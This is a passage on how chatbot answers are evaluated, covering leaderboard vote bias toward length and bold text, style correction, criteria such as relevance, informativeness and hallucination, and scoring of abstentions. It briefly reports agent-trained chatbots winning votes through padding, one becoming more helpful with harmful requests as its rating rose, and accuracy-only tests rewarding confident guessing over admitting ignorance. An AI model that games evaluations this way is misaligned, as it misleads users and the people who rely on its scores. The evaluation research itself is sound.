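Voters on public leaderboards tend to prefer longer answers. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then asked people to vote between anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

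Formatting is also correlated with votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website for comparing chatbots. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning when they controlled only for other formatting, and 11% higher odds when they also controlled for length and language. Answers with more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds.

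In the analysis of formatting alone, the figure for bold text was 30.1% when people voted after a single question but 7.4% when they voted after a longer conversation. Perhaps appearance matters less to people who have seen more of each chatbot. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable. In RSI Arena's first round, the lowest-rated chatbot, trained by the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent, gave answers shorter than 150 characters 21% of the time, and many of those probably left out something useful. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. The median length of the DeepSeek chatbot's answers rose from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 508, and the chatbot went from 207 rating points behind a reference chatbot from NVIDIA to 35 behind. The votes alone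 don't measure how much of the added text was informative.

A chatbot can also do better in votes while getting worse at something voters seldom test. The chatbot trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points against the same reference. Over the same period, its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5 (lower is safer).

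### Correcting votes for style

Some leaderboards try to remove the influence of style with statistics instead of asking voters more questions. Arena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, has shown style-corrected ratings by default since May 2025. The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula above, with a separate γ and d for length, headers, list items and bold text. Huang and colleagues used it for the rating changes just described. For each feature, the program counts how much of it appears in each answer, f_A and f_B, and calculates

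(f_A − f_B) ÷ (f_A + f_B)

It then rescales the results to make the features comparable. The method estimates the coefficients and the chatbots' strengths from the same votes, so it needs answers whose style varies from one comparison to the next to separate them. If one chatbot's answers were always longer than the other's by the same amount, votes between those two alone couldn't show whether it won because of its length or its strength.

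The museum example shows that the formula can't distinguish filler from useful information. Answer A has 25 words and answer B has 5, so the difference in length, using word counts for simplicity, is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Most of A's extra words are friendly filler and an invented visitor figure. Suppose a third answer reads only "10:00", leaving out the charge. The difference between B and this answer is 4 ÷ 6, also 0.67, but B's extra words answer half of the visitor's question. The correction for length is the same in both cases. If longer answers usually win because they are more complete, the correction removes some of the credit for completeness.

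The correction can change a ranking substantially. In RSI Arena's first round, it shrank the gap between the best and worst of the ten agent-trained chatbots from 365 points to 208. NVIDIA's reference chatbot led the best of the ten by 1,182 to 1,161 before the correction, but they were nearly level after it, at 1,094 and 1,095. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

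To test whether corrected rankings are better, Zilinskas and colleagues compared them with seven capability benchmarks that don't use votes. The ranking corrected for formatting matched all seven slightly less well than the raw ranking. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the differences was statistically clear, and the index didn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, so their large changes in rank couldn't be checked against it. Benchmarks also measure something narrower than the quality of an answer. Still, the results don't support treating the corrected ranking as the true one.

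The amount of style to remove also varies. In RSI Arena, the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 in the first round to −0.01 in the second, while the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39. Features such as length, lists and bold text often occur together, so the way the model splits their combined effect can change with the votes, the questions and the chatbots.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, because the difference between them shows how much a chatbot's rank depends on presentation. They also suggest testing whether formatting itself wins votes by varying it at random while keeping the content the same.

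Style correction could help the museum decide whether a new version of its chatbot wins only because it writes more, but it wouldn't reveal that the visitor figure is invented. A program can count words and bold text, but someone has to find the false statements before it can correct votes for them. Miroyan's team and Zhao's team had to assess individual citations before they could tell how much voters cared about accurate sourcing. Correcting votes for factual accuracy would require the same claim-by-claim checking as a separate score for correctness.

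## Defining the five criteria so that padding and omission both lower the score

Separate scores for each criterion help a developer only if raters know which faults should lower each score. Abeysinghe and Circi wanted the highest ratings to go to answers that give all the accurate and relevant information, leave out anything unnecessary, and are clear and concise. An answer that omits a needed fact, includes padding, states a falsehood or is unclear should therefore score lower on at least one of the five criteria.

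### The 2024 wording and its overlaps

The EdTalk raters worked from five short questions, and each left them something to decide for themselves.

| Criterion | Wording in the 2024 paper | What a rater still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | "If the facts presented are required by the question?" | Whether a useful fact that nobody asked for counts as required |
| Informativeness | "Are all the facts called by the question presented by the response?" | Which facts the question calls for |
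| Correctness | "How correct the generated response?" | Correct compared with what |
| Clarity | Whether the question calls for "a certain formatting", and "is the response brief or verbose?" | Whether unneeded facts count here as well as under relevance |
| Hallucination | "Is the answer a hallucinated reference, information etc.?" | Whether a true statement can be a hallucination |

To judge relevance, a rater checks the answer for facts that the question doesn't need, so padding lowers the score. For informativeness, the rater starts from the question and looks for facts missing from the answer, so omissions lower the score too.

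Clarity overlaps with relevance. In their slides, Circi and Abeysinghe define a clear response as one that keeps to the correct format "and is brief". An answer with ten unneeded facts therefore loses points under relevance for the facts and under clarity for the length, and the low clarity score may lead the developer to look for confusing wording that isn't there.

Correctness and hallucination overlap in a similar way. The LLM judge scored correctness against the supplied passages, so it could reasonably mark a figure missing from them as incorrect, hallucinated or both.

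Unclear criteria are common in this field. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, drew on about 300 papers and found that some definitions are too vague for raters to apply, while others are clear but conflict with other people's. For example, Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, rate search results on "coverage", which sounds like informativeness, but define it as how much of a passage deals with the query, which is closer to relevance.

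The word "correct" is just as ambiguous. Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024), in *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, studied a support chatbot at AFAS, a Dutch software company. They read about 500 decisions by support staff to accept or reject the chatbot's answers, with short reasons for the rejections, and one of the researchers spent a day watching an experienced employee work. They concluded that a correct answer has to be truthful, related to the question and complete, so their "correctness" combines three of the five criteria. The study also gives those three some independent support, since they match the reasons staff gave for rejecting real answers.

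Vague wording may be one reason the EdTalk raters had low agreement on correctness. It can't be the only reason, because they agreed most on clarity, which has the most confusingly worded question of the five.

### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice had already separated most of these faults in lectures at Harvard in 1967. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) tries to explain how listeners understand more than a speaker literally says. Grice proposed that listeners expect the speaker to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires, and divided this expectation into maxims under four headings.

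| Heading | Maxim, in brief | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Be as informative as required | Informativeness |
| Quantity | Be no more informative than required | Relevance |
| Quality | Don't say what you believe to be false | Correctness |
| Quality | Don't say what you lack adequate evidence for | Hallucination |
| Relation | Be relevant | Relevance |
| Manner | Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly | Clarity |

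Two of Grice's maxims match the relevance criterion, and he doubted that he needed both, since a speaker who stays relevant won't say too much. He also argued that extra information can do more than waste time, because it can raise side issues or mislead listeners who assume the speaker had a reason for including it. A visitor who asks only about opening hours and is also told that the car park has 60 spaces might conclude that parking is difficult.

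Grice's headings also resolve the overlap between clarity and relevance. Manner concerns how someone says something and quantity concerns how much information they give, so unneeded words belong under clarity and unneeded facts belong under relevance.

The match is looser for Grice's maxim of quality. It forbids saying what the speaker believes to be false, whereas a rater checks whether a chatbot's claim is true. Grice didn't intend the maxims as a marking scheme, so their resemblance to the five criteria doesn't show that the criteria are complete.

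### Relevance and informativeness as precision and recall

Counting makes the definitions firmer. An evaluator splits the answer into claims, which are statements that someone can check one at a time, and lists the called-for facts, which are the facts that a complete answer must contain. Four of the criteria then become shares:

- relevance = claims that the question calls for ÷ all claims in the answer
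- informativeness = called-for facts correctly supplied ÷ all called-for facts
- correctness = true claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- hallucination share = claims with no support ÷ all claims in the answer

A high share is good except for hallucination. Subtracting the hallucination share from 1 gives a score that rises with quality like the others.

Relevance corresponds to precision and informativeness to recall, two measures used for search engines. Precision is the share of the results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. A search engine can get perfect recall by returning every document it has, but its precision will be very low. Similarly, a chatbot can get perfect informativeness by reciting the museum's entire website, but its relevance will be very low. If it gives only a single useful fact, its relevance will be perfect but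 its informativeness will be low.

The usual way to combine precision and recall is a figure called F1:

F1 = 2 × relevance × informativeness ÷ (relevance + informativeness)

F1 stays close to the lower of relevance and informativeness. If a question calls for 100 facts and the answer supplies one, with no padding, relevance is 1.0 and informativeness is 0.01. Their ordinary average is about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.02.

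Researchers who study factual accuracy use "precision" differently, to mean the share of an answer's claims that are correct, which corresponds to correctness here. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) explains that most tests of long answers measure this kind of precision but few measure recall, and that a chatbot could get full marks on a precision test by making one safe claim.

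### Four answers to one question

Suppose a visitor asks the museum's chatbot for Sunday's opening time, closing time and entry charge, and for the location of the entrance and the parking. The five called-for facts are that the museum opens at 10:00, closes at 16:00 and is free, that the entrance is on Mill Lane, and that visitors can park behind the building. Consider four possible answers:

- The complete answer gives the five facts and nothing else.
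- The padded answer gives the five facts and five true statements about the museum's history.
- The omitting answer gives only the opening time and the free entry.
- The fabricating answer gets four facts right but sends the visitor to a car park on Station Road that doesn't exist.

| Answer | Claims | Relevance | Informativeness | F1 | Correctness | Hallucination share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
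| Complete | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Padded | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Omitting | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fabricating | 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The padded answer and the incomplete one are both fully correct, so a developer who checked only whether the claims were true would find nothing wrong with either. Low relevance reveals the padding, and low informativeness reveals the omission. F1 doesn't show which of the two faults lowered it, so it can't replace the separate scores.

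F1 also penalizes omission slightly more than padding. Adding one unneeded claim to the complete answer lowers F1 to 0.91, while leaving out one fact lowers it to 0.89. For the museum's visitors, omission is probably worse than padding by a wider margin, because a missing closing time can spoil a trip and an extra sentence of history takes a few seconds to read.

The answer with the fabrication still scores 1.0 for relevance because the visitor did ask about parking. If relevance were calculated like a search engine's precision, only correct matches would count and the score would be 0.8. Judging relevance separately from truth keeps a false answer from being scored as off topic. Hosking and colleagues found raters making the opposite mistake, reporting factual errors in answers that were only off topic.

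Padding can improve scores that are calculated as shares. If the chatbot adds the five statements about history to the answer that contains the fabrication, correctness rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the hallucination share falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the visitor still drives to a car park that doesn't exist. Relevance falls to 0.5, which reveals the padding, but an evaluator should still report the number of false claims beside the hallucination share.

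Each extra claim is also another chance to be wrong. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 Arabic questions, many chosen because they tend to provoke hallucinations, and asked for brief answers. Among the best-performing models, the wordier ones more often added unsupported details to otherwise correct answers. Claude Opus 4, which averaged about 25 words, did this more often than GPT-5, which averaged 8. But short answers could also be false, and OpenAI's o3, which averaged only five words, gave hallucinated answers to more than 80% of the questions.

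### Deciding what a question calls for

Relevance and informativeness both depend on the list of called-for facts, which can include facts the question doesn't literally ask for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats an example in which one person says they are low on gas and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The first person didn't ask a question, but the purpose of their remark made the reply relevant. Likewise, if the museum is closed this Sunday for a wedding, that fact belongs on the list even though the visitor asked only about the usual hours.

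A plain list also fails when many different answers would be equally good. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues dealt with this in GAMUT, a test of 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. An answer must contain every item on some lists, such as the main ingredients of a dish, but only enough items from a larger pool on others, such as two dishes that use a certain ingredient.

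The museum could use the same method if a parent asks what children can do there. If each of the seven activities on the list counted as a called-for fact, an answer that describes two of them would score only 0.29 for informativeness. The answer would get full marks if the museum instead counted "describes at least two activities" as a single called-for fact.

Sometimes the order of the facts matters too. Directions to the museum can get the visitor lost if every step is true but the steps are in the wrong order. GAMUT checks the order separately, and an evaluator using the formulas could add it to the list as another fact.

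GAMUT gives some credit for helpful background, but the relevance formula would count it as padding unless it was on the list. One solution is to sort claims into required, useful and unneeded. Relevance can then credit both required and useful claims, while informativeness counts only the required ones. The chatbot could mention that last entry is at 15:30, or leave it out, without losing points.

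### Errors and hallucinations

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination means saying something false or something unsupported. OpenAI's page *Why language models hallucinate* calls hallucinations "plausible but false statements". But as Lassche and colleagues point out, a hallucinated answer can be correct if hallucination means going beyond the supplied text.

According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), researchers first used "hallucination" for text that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary containing details that weren't in the article. After large language models arrived, many extended the word to false statements about the world.

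Some authors use both meanings without reconciling them. Alansari and Luqman write in their introduction that content unsupported by the context is a hallucination even if it is factually correct, but their rating rules treat every hallucination as an error. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) puts unfaithfulness to the prompt or context in a separate category from factual hallucinations, which it divides into statements that contradict known facts and statements about things the model invented.

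*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to combine them. It defines hallucination as an inaccurate model, visible in the output, of a "world" such as a knowledge base or a document to summarise. Evaluators who use this definition must state what they are checking against, but the museum would still have to decide which world to choose when its web page is out of date.

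Rating chatbots is simpler when raters ask separately whether a claim is true and whether it has support. A hallucination is then a claim the model made up, with no support in its sources or in the world.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The opening time from the museum's current page: no fault | A closing time copied from an outdated page: an error but not a hallucination |
| Unsupported | A made-up visitor figure that happens to be right: a hallucination but not an error | A made-up car park: both an error and a hallucination |

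The two kinds of error need different fixes. If the chatbot copied an old closing time, the museum should update its page. If the chatbot made up a car park, the page may be correct, and the developer should check the model or its instructions.

Raters will seldom find a claim that is true but unsupported, because they usually need a source to confirm that it is true, and that source also supports it. They would find more such claims if only the chatbot's own documents counted as support. Suppose the chatbot says that the building used to be a corn mill, which is in a local history book but not on the museum's website. A developer who wants strict adherence to the documents, as Abeysinghe and Circi did, should count that claim as unfaithful to the documents rather than as a hallucination, so that people reading the scores don't think the chatbot made it up.

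Raters will also find claims that nobody can check. If they count these as hallucinations and leave them out of the correctness score, they don't have to guess whether the claims are true.

Kim and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which only a confident wrong answer is a hallucination. They argue that such an answer is more dangerous because it gives the reader no cue to check it. In their audit of 91 papers, 35% defined hallucination this way. When they surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 said hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

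They also suggest a test that could help a developer after a rater finds a hallucination. The developer asks the question again in about ten different wordings. If any of them produces the right answer, the model can reach the information but doesn't do so reliably, and changing the prompt may be enough. If none does, the model probably needs new information or further training. Failing on all ten doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because another wording might still produce the right answer.

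### Scoring "I don't know"

The reply "I don't know" makes no claims about the museum. Its informativeness is 0 ÷ 5, or 0, but its relevance, correctness and hallucination share are all 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Abeysinghe and Circi's instructions allowed EdTalk to give this reply, but none of their five questions covers it.

When a chatbot declines to answer, a workable rule is to record 0 for informativeness and leave relevance, correctness and hallucination blank. If the evaluator filled the blanks with perfect scores, a chatbot that never answered would get 0 for informativeness and 1.0 for everything else, including clarity, for an average of 0.8. If the evaluator filled them with the worst scores, an honest refusal would look as bad as an entirely made-up answer. Blanks let a chatbot raise its average correctness by refusing hard questions, so the evaluator has to report the refusal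 rate beside the scores.

The rule needs an exception for questions that have no available answer. If the museum hasn't decided its Christmas hours, the called-for fact is that nobody knows them yet. An answer that says so scores 1.0 on informativeness.

Many tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this rewards guessing, because a guess might earn a point when admitting ignorance never does. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

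A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0 only if

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points, the model has to be more than 75% likely to be right.

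Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the apparent value of a simple safeguard. Each of four models answered every question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, but when each wrong answer lost 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The pattern was the same for the other three models.

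The researchers then told the models how their answers would be scored. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of this work, suggests adding an instruction to answer only above a stated level of confidence. With the scoring stated, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

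Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be. The museum's developer could set this for them in the chatbot's instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during training can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

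### Penalising a fabrication once or twice

The invented car park lowers the correctness and hallucination scores, and informativeness stays at 0.8 because the visitor never learns where to park. Whether that is too harsh depends on how readily the chatbot should guess.

Suppose the chatbot has reliable information on four of the five facts but not on the parking. If it leaves the parking out, informativeness is 0.8, correctness is 1.0 and the hallucination share is 0. If it guesses right, informativeness rises to 1.0 and the guess counts as supported, because it matches the list of called-for facts. If it guesses wrong, informativeness stays at 0.8, correctness falls to 0.8 and the hallucination share rises to 0.2. If informativeness were the only criterion, guessing could therefore raise the score but never lower it.

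An evaluator who adds the informativeness and correctness scores gives 0.2 for a right guess and takes away 0.2 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score if the chatbot is more than 50% likely to be right. Adding the hallucination score as well doubles the penalty for a wrong guess and raises the threshold to 67%. A developer may well want to discourage less confident guesses by penalising fabrication twice, but should do so deliberately, not by accident through overlapping definitions.

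GAMUT's scoring is stricter still. A fact that the answer supplies earns 1 point, a missing fact earns 0 and a contradicted fact costs 2. Leaving aside partly right answers and differences in importance, the formula is

score = (supplied − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (supplied + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The fabricating answer would get (4 − 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.33, less than the 0.4 for the answer that gave only two facts. If the chatbot had left the parking out, it would have scored 0.8. In this example, guessing raises the expected score only if the chatbot is more than 70% likely to be right. But GAMUT's judge compares the answer with a list of expected facts, so an invented visitor figure unrelated to the list would not lower this score, though it would count towards the hallucination share.

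Another option is to give each fault its own criterion. Hu and colleagues altered a summary in which Josh will call Brian after work to discuss buying a tablet. Deleting the call lowers informativeness, adding that it will happen around 6 PM is a hallucination, and saying that Josh will not call is a contradiction. This works well for summaries, where every claim can be checked against the source. But if the museum chatbot's correctness score ignored invented claims, an answer with a made-up car park could still get a perfect 1.0. It is safer to let the fabrication lower both the correctness and hallucination scores in the profile, and to decide whether to count it twice only when combining them.

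### Defining clarity for a particular reader

Clarity is how easily the intended reader can understand the answer, given its wording, order and format. Unlike the other four criteria, it can't be calculated by counting claims, because two answers can make the same claims while one is much easier to read.

To tell a clarity problem from a relevance problem, a rater can imagine rewriting the answer without adding, removing or changing any claim. If the rewritten version would be easier to read, the original has a clarity problem. If the answer would improve only by losing some claims, it has a relevance problem.

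Length then counts against an answer only when it comes from wordiness. "Entry is free" and "There is no charge of any kind that visitors have to pay in order to enter" make the same claim, so the longer version loses points only for clarity. Likewise, the EdTalk answer that gave its list of school challenges twice should have lost points for clarity but not for relevance, because the second list added no new claims. Hu and colleagues also treat repetition as a fault of fluency, along with awkward word order.

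The rater needs to know who the answer is for. The museum might choose an adult who has never visited and is reading on a phone. That reader may find "Sun 10–16, free, P at rear" too compressed, while a coach driver who brings groups every week might prefer it. If no reader is specified, raters will tend to judge whether the answer is clear to them, and an expert may not notice an unexplained term.

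Raters must also keep clarity out of the other scores. Alansari and Luqman told their raters to mark a response as free of hallucination if it contained the right answer in clumsy language. Conversely, a false response can deserve full marks for clarity if it is smoothly written.

### Faults that the five criteria miss

An answer can score perfectly on all five criteria and still do harm. If someone asks how to disable a museum's alarm, a chatbot could reply with relevant, complete, true and clearly written instructions, when the right response may be to refuse. Developers therefore have to test safety separately.

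The five criteria also omit tone. Grice set aside maxims such as "Be polite" because his maxims were meant to serve the exchange of information. A line such as "We'd love to see you!" makes no checkable claim, so it affects neither relevance nor correctness. A museum that wants its chatbot to sound welcoming needs a separate criterion for tone.

The formulas also penalize all false claims equally. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator, and that overstating the capacity is worse than a small mistake in study material. Lassche and colleagues similarly judged truthfulness more urgent than completeness, because a customer can ask a follow-up question about an incomplete answer but may act on a false one.

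Calibrated uncertainty is harder to add because an evaluator needs many answers to judge it. When a calibrated chatbot says it is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. Hedging also doesn't affect the five scores. "I think there's a car park on Station Road" is just as false and unsupported as the same claim without "I think", although it gives the visitor a reason to check. Kim and colleagues would classify the hedged claim as expressed uncertainty instead of a hallucination. An evaluator can keep the same formulas, mark the hedged claims, and compare how often hedged and unhedged claims are true. If they are true equally often, the hedges give visitors no useful warning.

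## Turning the definitions into checks and scales

Before raters can apply a definition such as "the share of called-for facts that the answer supplies", an evaluator has to decide which text to break into claims, how many levels each score should have, and whether the same criteria suit every question.

### Which text to break into claims

Claim-by-claim checking usually starts from the answer. The rater splits it into claims and checks each one. The museum chatbot's answer A, which includes the invented visitor figure, splits into four claims.

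| Claim in answer A | Does the question call for it? | Is it true? | Does it have support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors open at 10 on Sundays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entry is free | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4,200 people visit every Sunday | No | Very probably not | No |
| Free entry may be the reason | No | Nobody can check | No |

A rater can score relevance, correctness and hallucination in one pass through the claims, but the scores depend on how finely the rater splits the text. Two of the four claims are needed to answer the question, so relevance is 0.5, but a rater who treats the last two as one claim gets 0.67. Raters need a common rule, such as counting anything that could be false by itself as a separate claim.

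This method is bad at finding omissions. If an answer should give five facts but gives only two, the rater lists two claims and finds both true. If the rater splits the reference answer instead, the list has five items, and the answer fails three of them.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much this choice matters to an LLM judge. In a single request, each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partially supported.

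The questions came from three datasets, 200 from each. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, ASQA's are ambiguous and need an answer that covers several readings, and QAMPARI's have a list of correct answers. Each question had two candidate answers. One was an exact copy of the reference answer. The other was a wrong answer in TruthfulQA, and in ASQA and QAMPARI it contained only the first half of the expected short answers.

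The table shows how often the verdicts matched the labels, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite. The last column gives the average number of tokens per ASQA request.

| What the judge splits | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens (ASQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 97.2% | 63.1% | 95.2% | 517 |
| Nothing: an undivided rubric that names correctness and completeness | 95.6% | 75.6% | 99.4% | 442 |
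| The reference | 97.1% | 92.5% | 99.6% | 568 |
| Both | 97.6% | 81.9% | 98.8% | 764 |

On ASQA, judges that split the answer were 7 to 16 points less accurate than judges with the undivided rubric and used more tokens. When GPT-4.1 split the answer, it recognised only 16% of the half-complete answers, compared with 46.5% under the undivided rubric and 87% when it split the reference. Judges that split the reference were 12.5 to 21 points more accurate than those with the undivided rubric and used 28–29% more tokens. In a smaller test, telling the judge to consider completeness while it split the answer didn't close the gap.

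On QAMPARI, the undivided rubric already caught nearly every incomplete list, so splitting the reference used 63–69% more tokens for almost no gain. On TruthfulQA, where the faults are false statements, splitting the answer worked at least as well as the undivided rubric with every judge and used slightly fewer tokens.

Splitting both texts didn't combine the strengths of splitting each one alone. On ASQA it scored about 11 points lower than splitting only the reference, perhaps because the judge had to reach one verdict from two different findings. An evaluator with five criteria can avoid this by using each list for a separate score.

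The ASQA result depends on labels that Zhang built mechanically. For example, one question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The candidate answer, 28 July 1923, is right, but it is labelled "partially supported" because the reference answer adds that work on the arch began in 1928. Most people who asked that question would be satisfied with the date.

Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with nine of the mechanical labels, all from ASQA, judging those answers fully supported. Scoring against the hand labels reversed the ranking. Judges that split the answer got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, judges using the undivided rubric got 52 or 53, and judges that split the reference got 50 to 52. With one labeller and such small differences, the reversal can't establish which design is better in general. It does show the danger of a reference that contains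 more than the question calls for, because a judge working through it will mark good answers down. For the museum, the text to split is the list of facts the question calls for, not a page of everything the staff know.

The output format may have held back all the designs that split something. It put the verdict before the lists of claims, so a judge that followed the format chose its verdict before writing the lists. An evaluator could ask for the lists first and see whether the verdicts improve.

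Raters should split the answer into parts to check correctness, hallucination and relevance, because those faults are in what the answer says. To check informativeness, they should split the reference instead, because they can't find omitted information by looking only at the answer. *Check-Eval* (2024) had already taken a similar approach, measuring recall with a checklist drawn from the reference and precision with one drawn from the answer.

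### Facts that come in groups or in order

GAMUT's fact lists allow for order and for several equally good answers. To write them, Chen and colleagues had people and a language model describe each complete answer with five types of item. They then used fixed rules to turn each type into simple checks. The museum examples below are invented.

| Type of item | Museum example | Checks it becomes |
|---|---|---|
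| Single fact | Entry is free | One check |
| Strict list | The two forms a school group must bring | One check per form |
| Flexible list | Seven activities for children | "Describes at least two of these seven", plus a less important check for each activity |
| Process | How to book a school visit | One check per step, plus "gives the steps in this order" |
| Relationship | How membership differs from a day ticket | One check that the answer compares the two, plus one per difference |

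The person who writes the checks has to think about structure, but the judge only has to look for one thing at a time. A GAMUT question needs 15 checks on average. Chen and colleagues argue that a flat list of independent facts would misrepresent 98% of their questions, but that figure includes questions whose only structure is a strict list, which can be turned into ordinary one-fact checks. A safer minimum is 86%, the share of questions with flexible lists. A chatbot that mostly answers questions about opening hours will need flexible lists much less often.

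GAMUT's results also suggest that an evaluator who splits only the answer would miss many omissions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contradicted 4% of the checks but left 29% unanswered.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that structure matters in long reports. It arranges the expected facts in a tree, with main topics near the root and details further out. Three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10. The share of facts covered had an average rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings. A score that used the same verdicts but also accounted for each fact's place in the tree reached 0.83. Two reports can cover the same number of facts even if one touches every main topic and the other covers a single topic exhaustively, and the experts evidently cared about this difference.

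### Scales, yes/no items and deductions

A five-level scale works badly if its levels mix several qualities. For example, if a 3 means "mostly correct and fairly well explained", an answer that is entirely correct but badly explained fits no level, and two careful raters may score it differently. Park, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TRUEBench*, give this as a reason to replace such scales with separate yes/no items.

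*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared yes/no items with an overall score from 1 to 10. Sixteen models answered 1,000 real requests in Brazilian Portuguese, and three LLM judges from different companies marked the answers both ways. With overall scores, the two judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. With yes/no items, they agreed on 14, and on all 16 after the researchers removed 35% of the items as faulty.

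The perfect agreement is partly a result of how the items were chosen. Any item that the two best models failed and the worst model passed was removed, which discarded evidence against the existing ranking. The figure of 14 is more trustworthy. The overall scores also produced similar rankings across judges, with an average correlation of 0.986, so most disagreements were between models ranked close together. Prosa compared the items with a single overall score, not with a five-level scale for one criterion.

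Other studies varied the number of levels for the same item. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), LLM judges marked each item for a long research report as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Their agreement with human experts, measured by macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict), was between 0.53 and 0.57. It rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the researchers counted "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied". Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in DRBench Pro, where the best judge's agreement rose from 0.81 to 0.89.

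Some of that rise is luck, because people agree more often by chance when they have fewer options. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Participants rated political texts on two five-level scales, and the average share who chose the most common rating was 49% on one scale and 51% on the other. After the researchers reduced the five levels to two, both figures rose to 72%, which is barely above chance. Most texts had five raters, and five people choosing at random would average 69% with two levels, compared with 46% with five.

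After the same correction, ResearchRubrics still shows a real but smaller gain. If all verdicts were equally common, guessing would score 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.50 with two. The best judge covered about 34% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement with three verdicts and 47% with two. Both teams merged the verdicts afterwards instead of asking the judges a yes/no question, so judges might have done better or worse if "partly" had never been an option.

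Five levels can also work reasonably well for a quality that comes in degrees. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), two raters who had practised on the same 12 examples used five levels to rate how far 95 passages leaned politically. They chose the same level 62% of the time and were within one level of each other 90% of the time.

Yes/no items don't guarantee agreement either. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physicians' verdicts on whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. About 77% of the verdicts were "met", so two physicians answering at random at that rate would differ 35% of the time, which puts chance-corrected agreement a little under 0.4. That is only slightly higher than the EdTalk raters' agreement on relevance, which they rated on a five-level scale.

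Differences between the criteria explained at most 7% of the variation in the physicians' disagreement, so rewording the criteria would probably not have helped much. Missing context or an ambiguous request more than doubled the odds that the physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. The museum would do better to show raters the whole conversation and the current facts than to keep rewording its checks.

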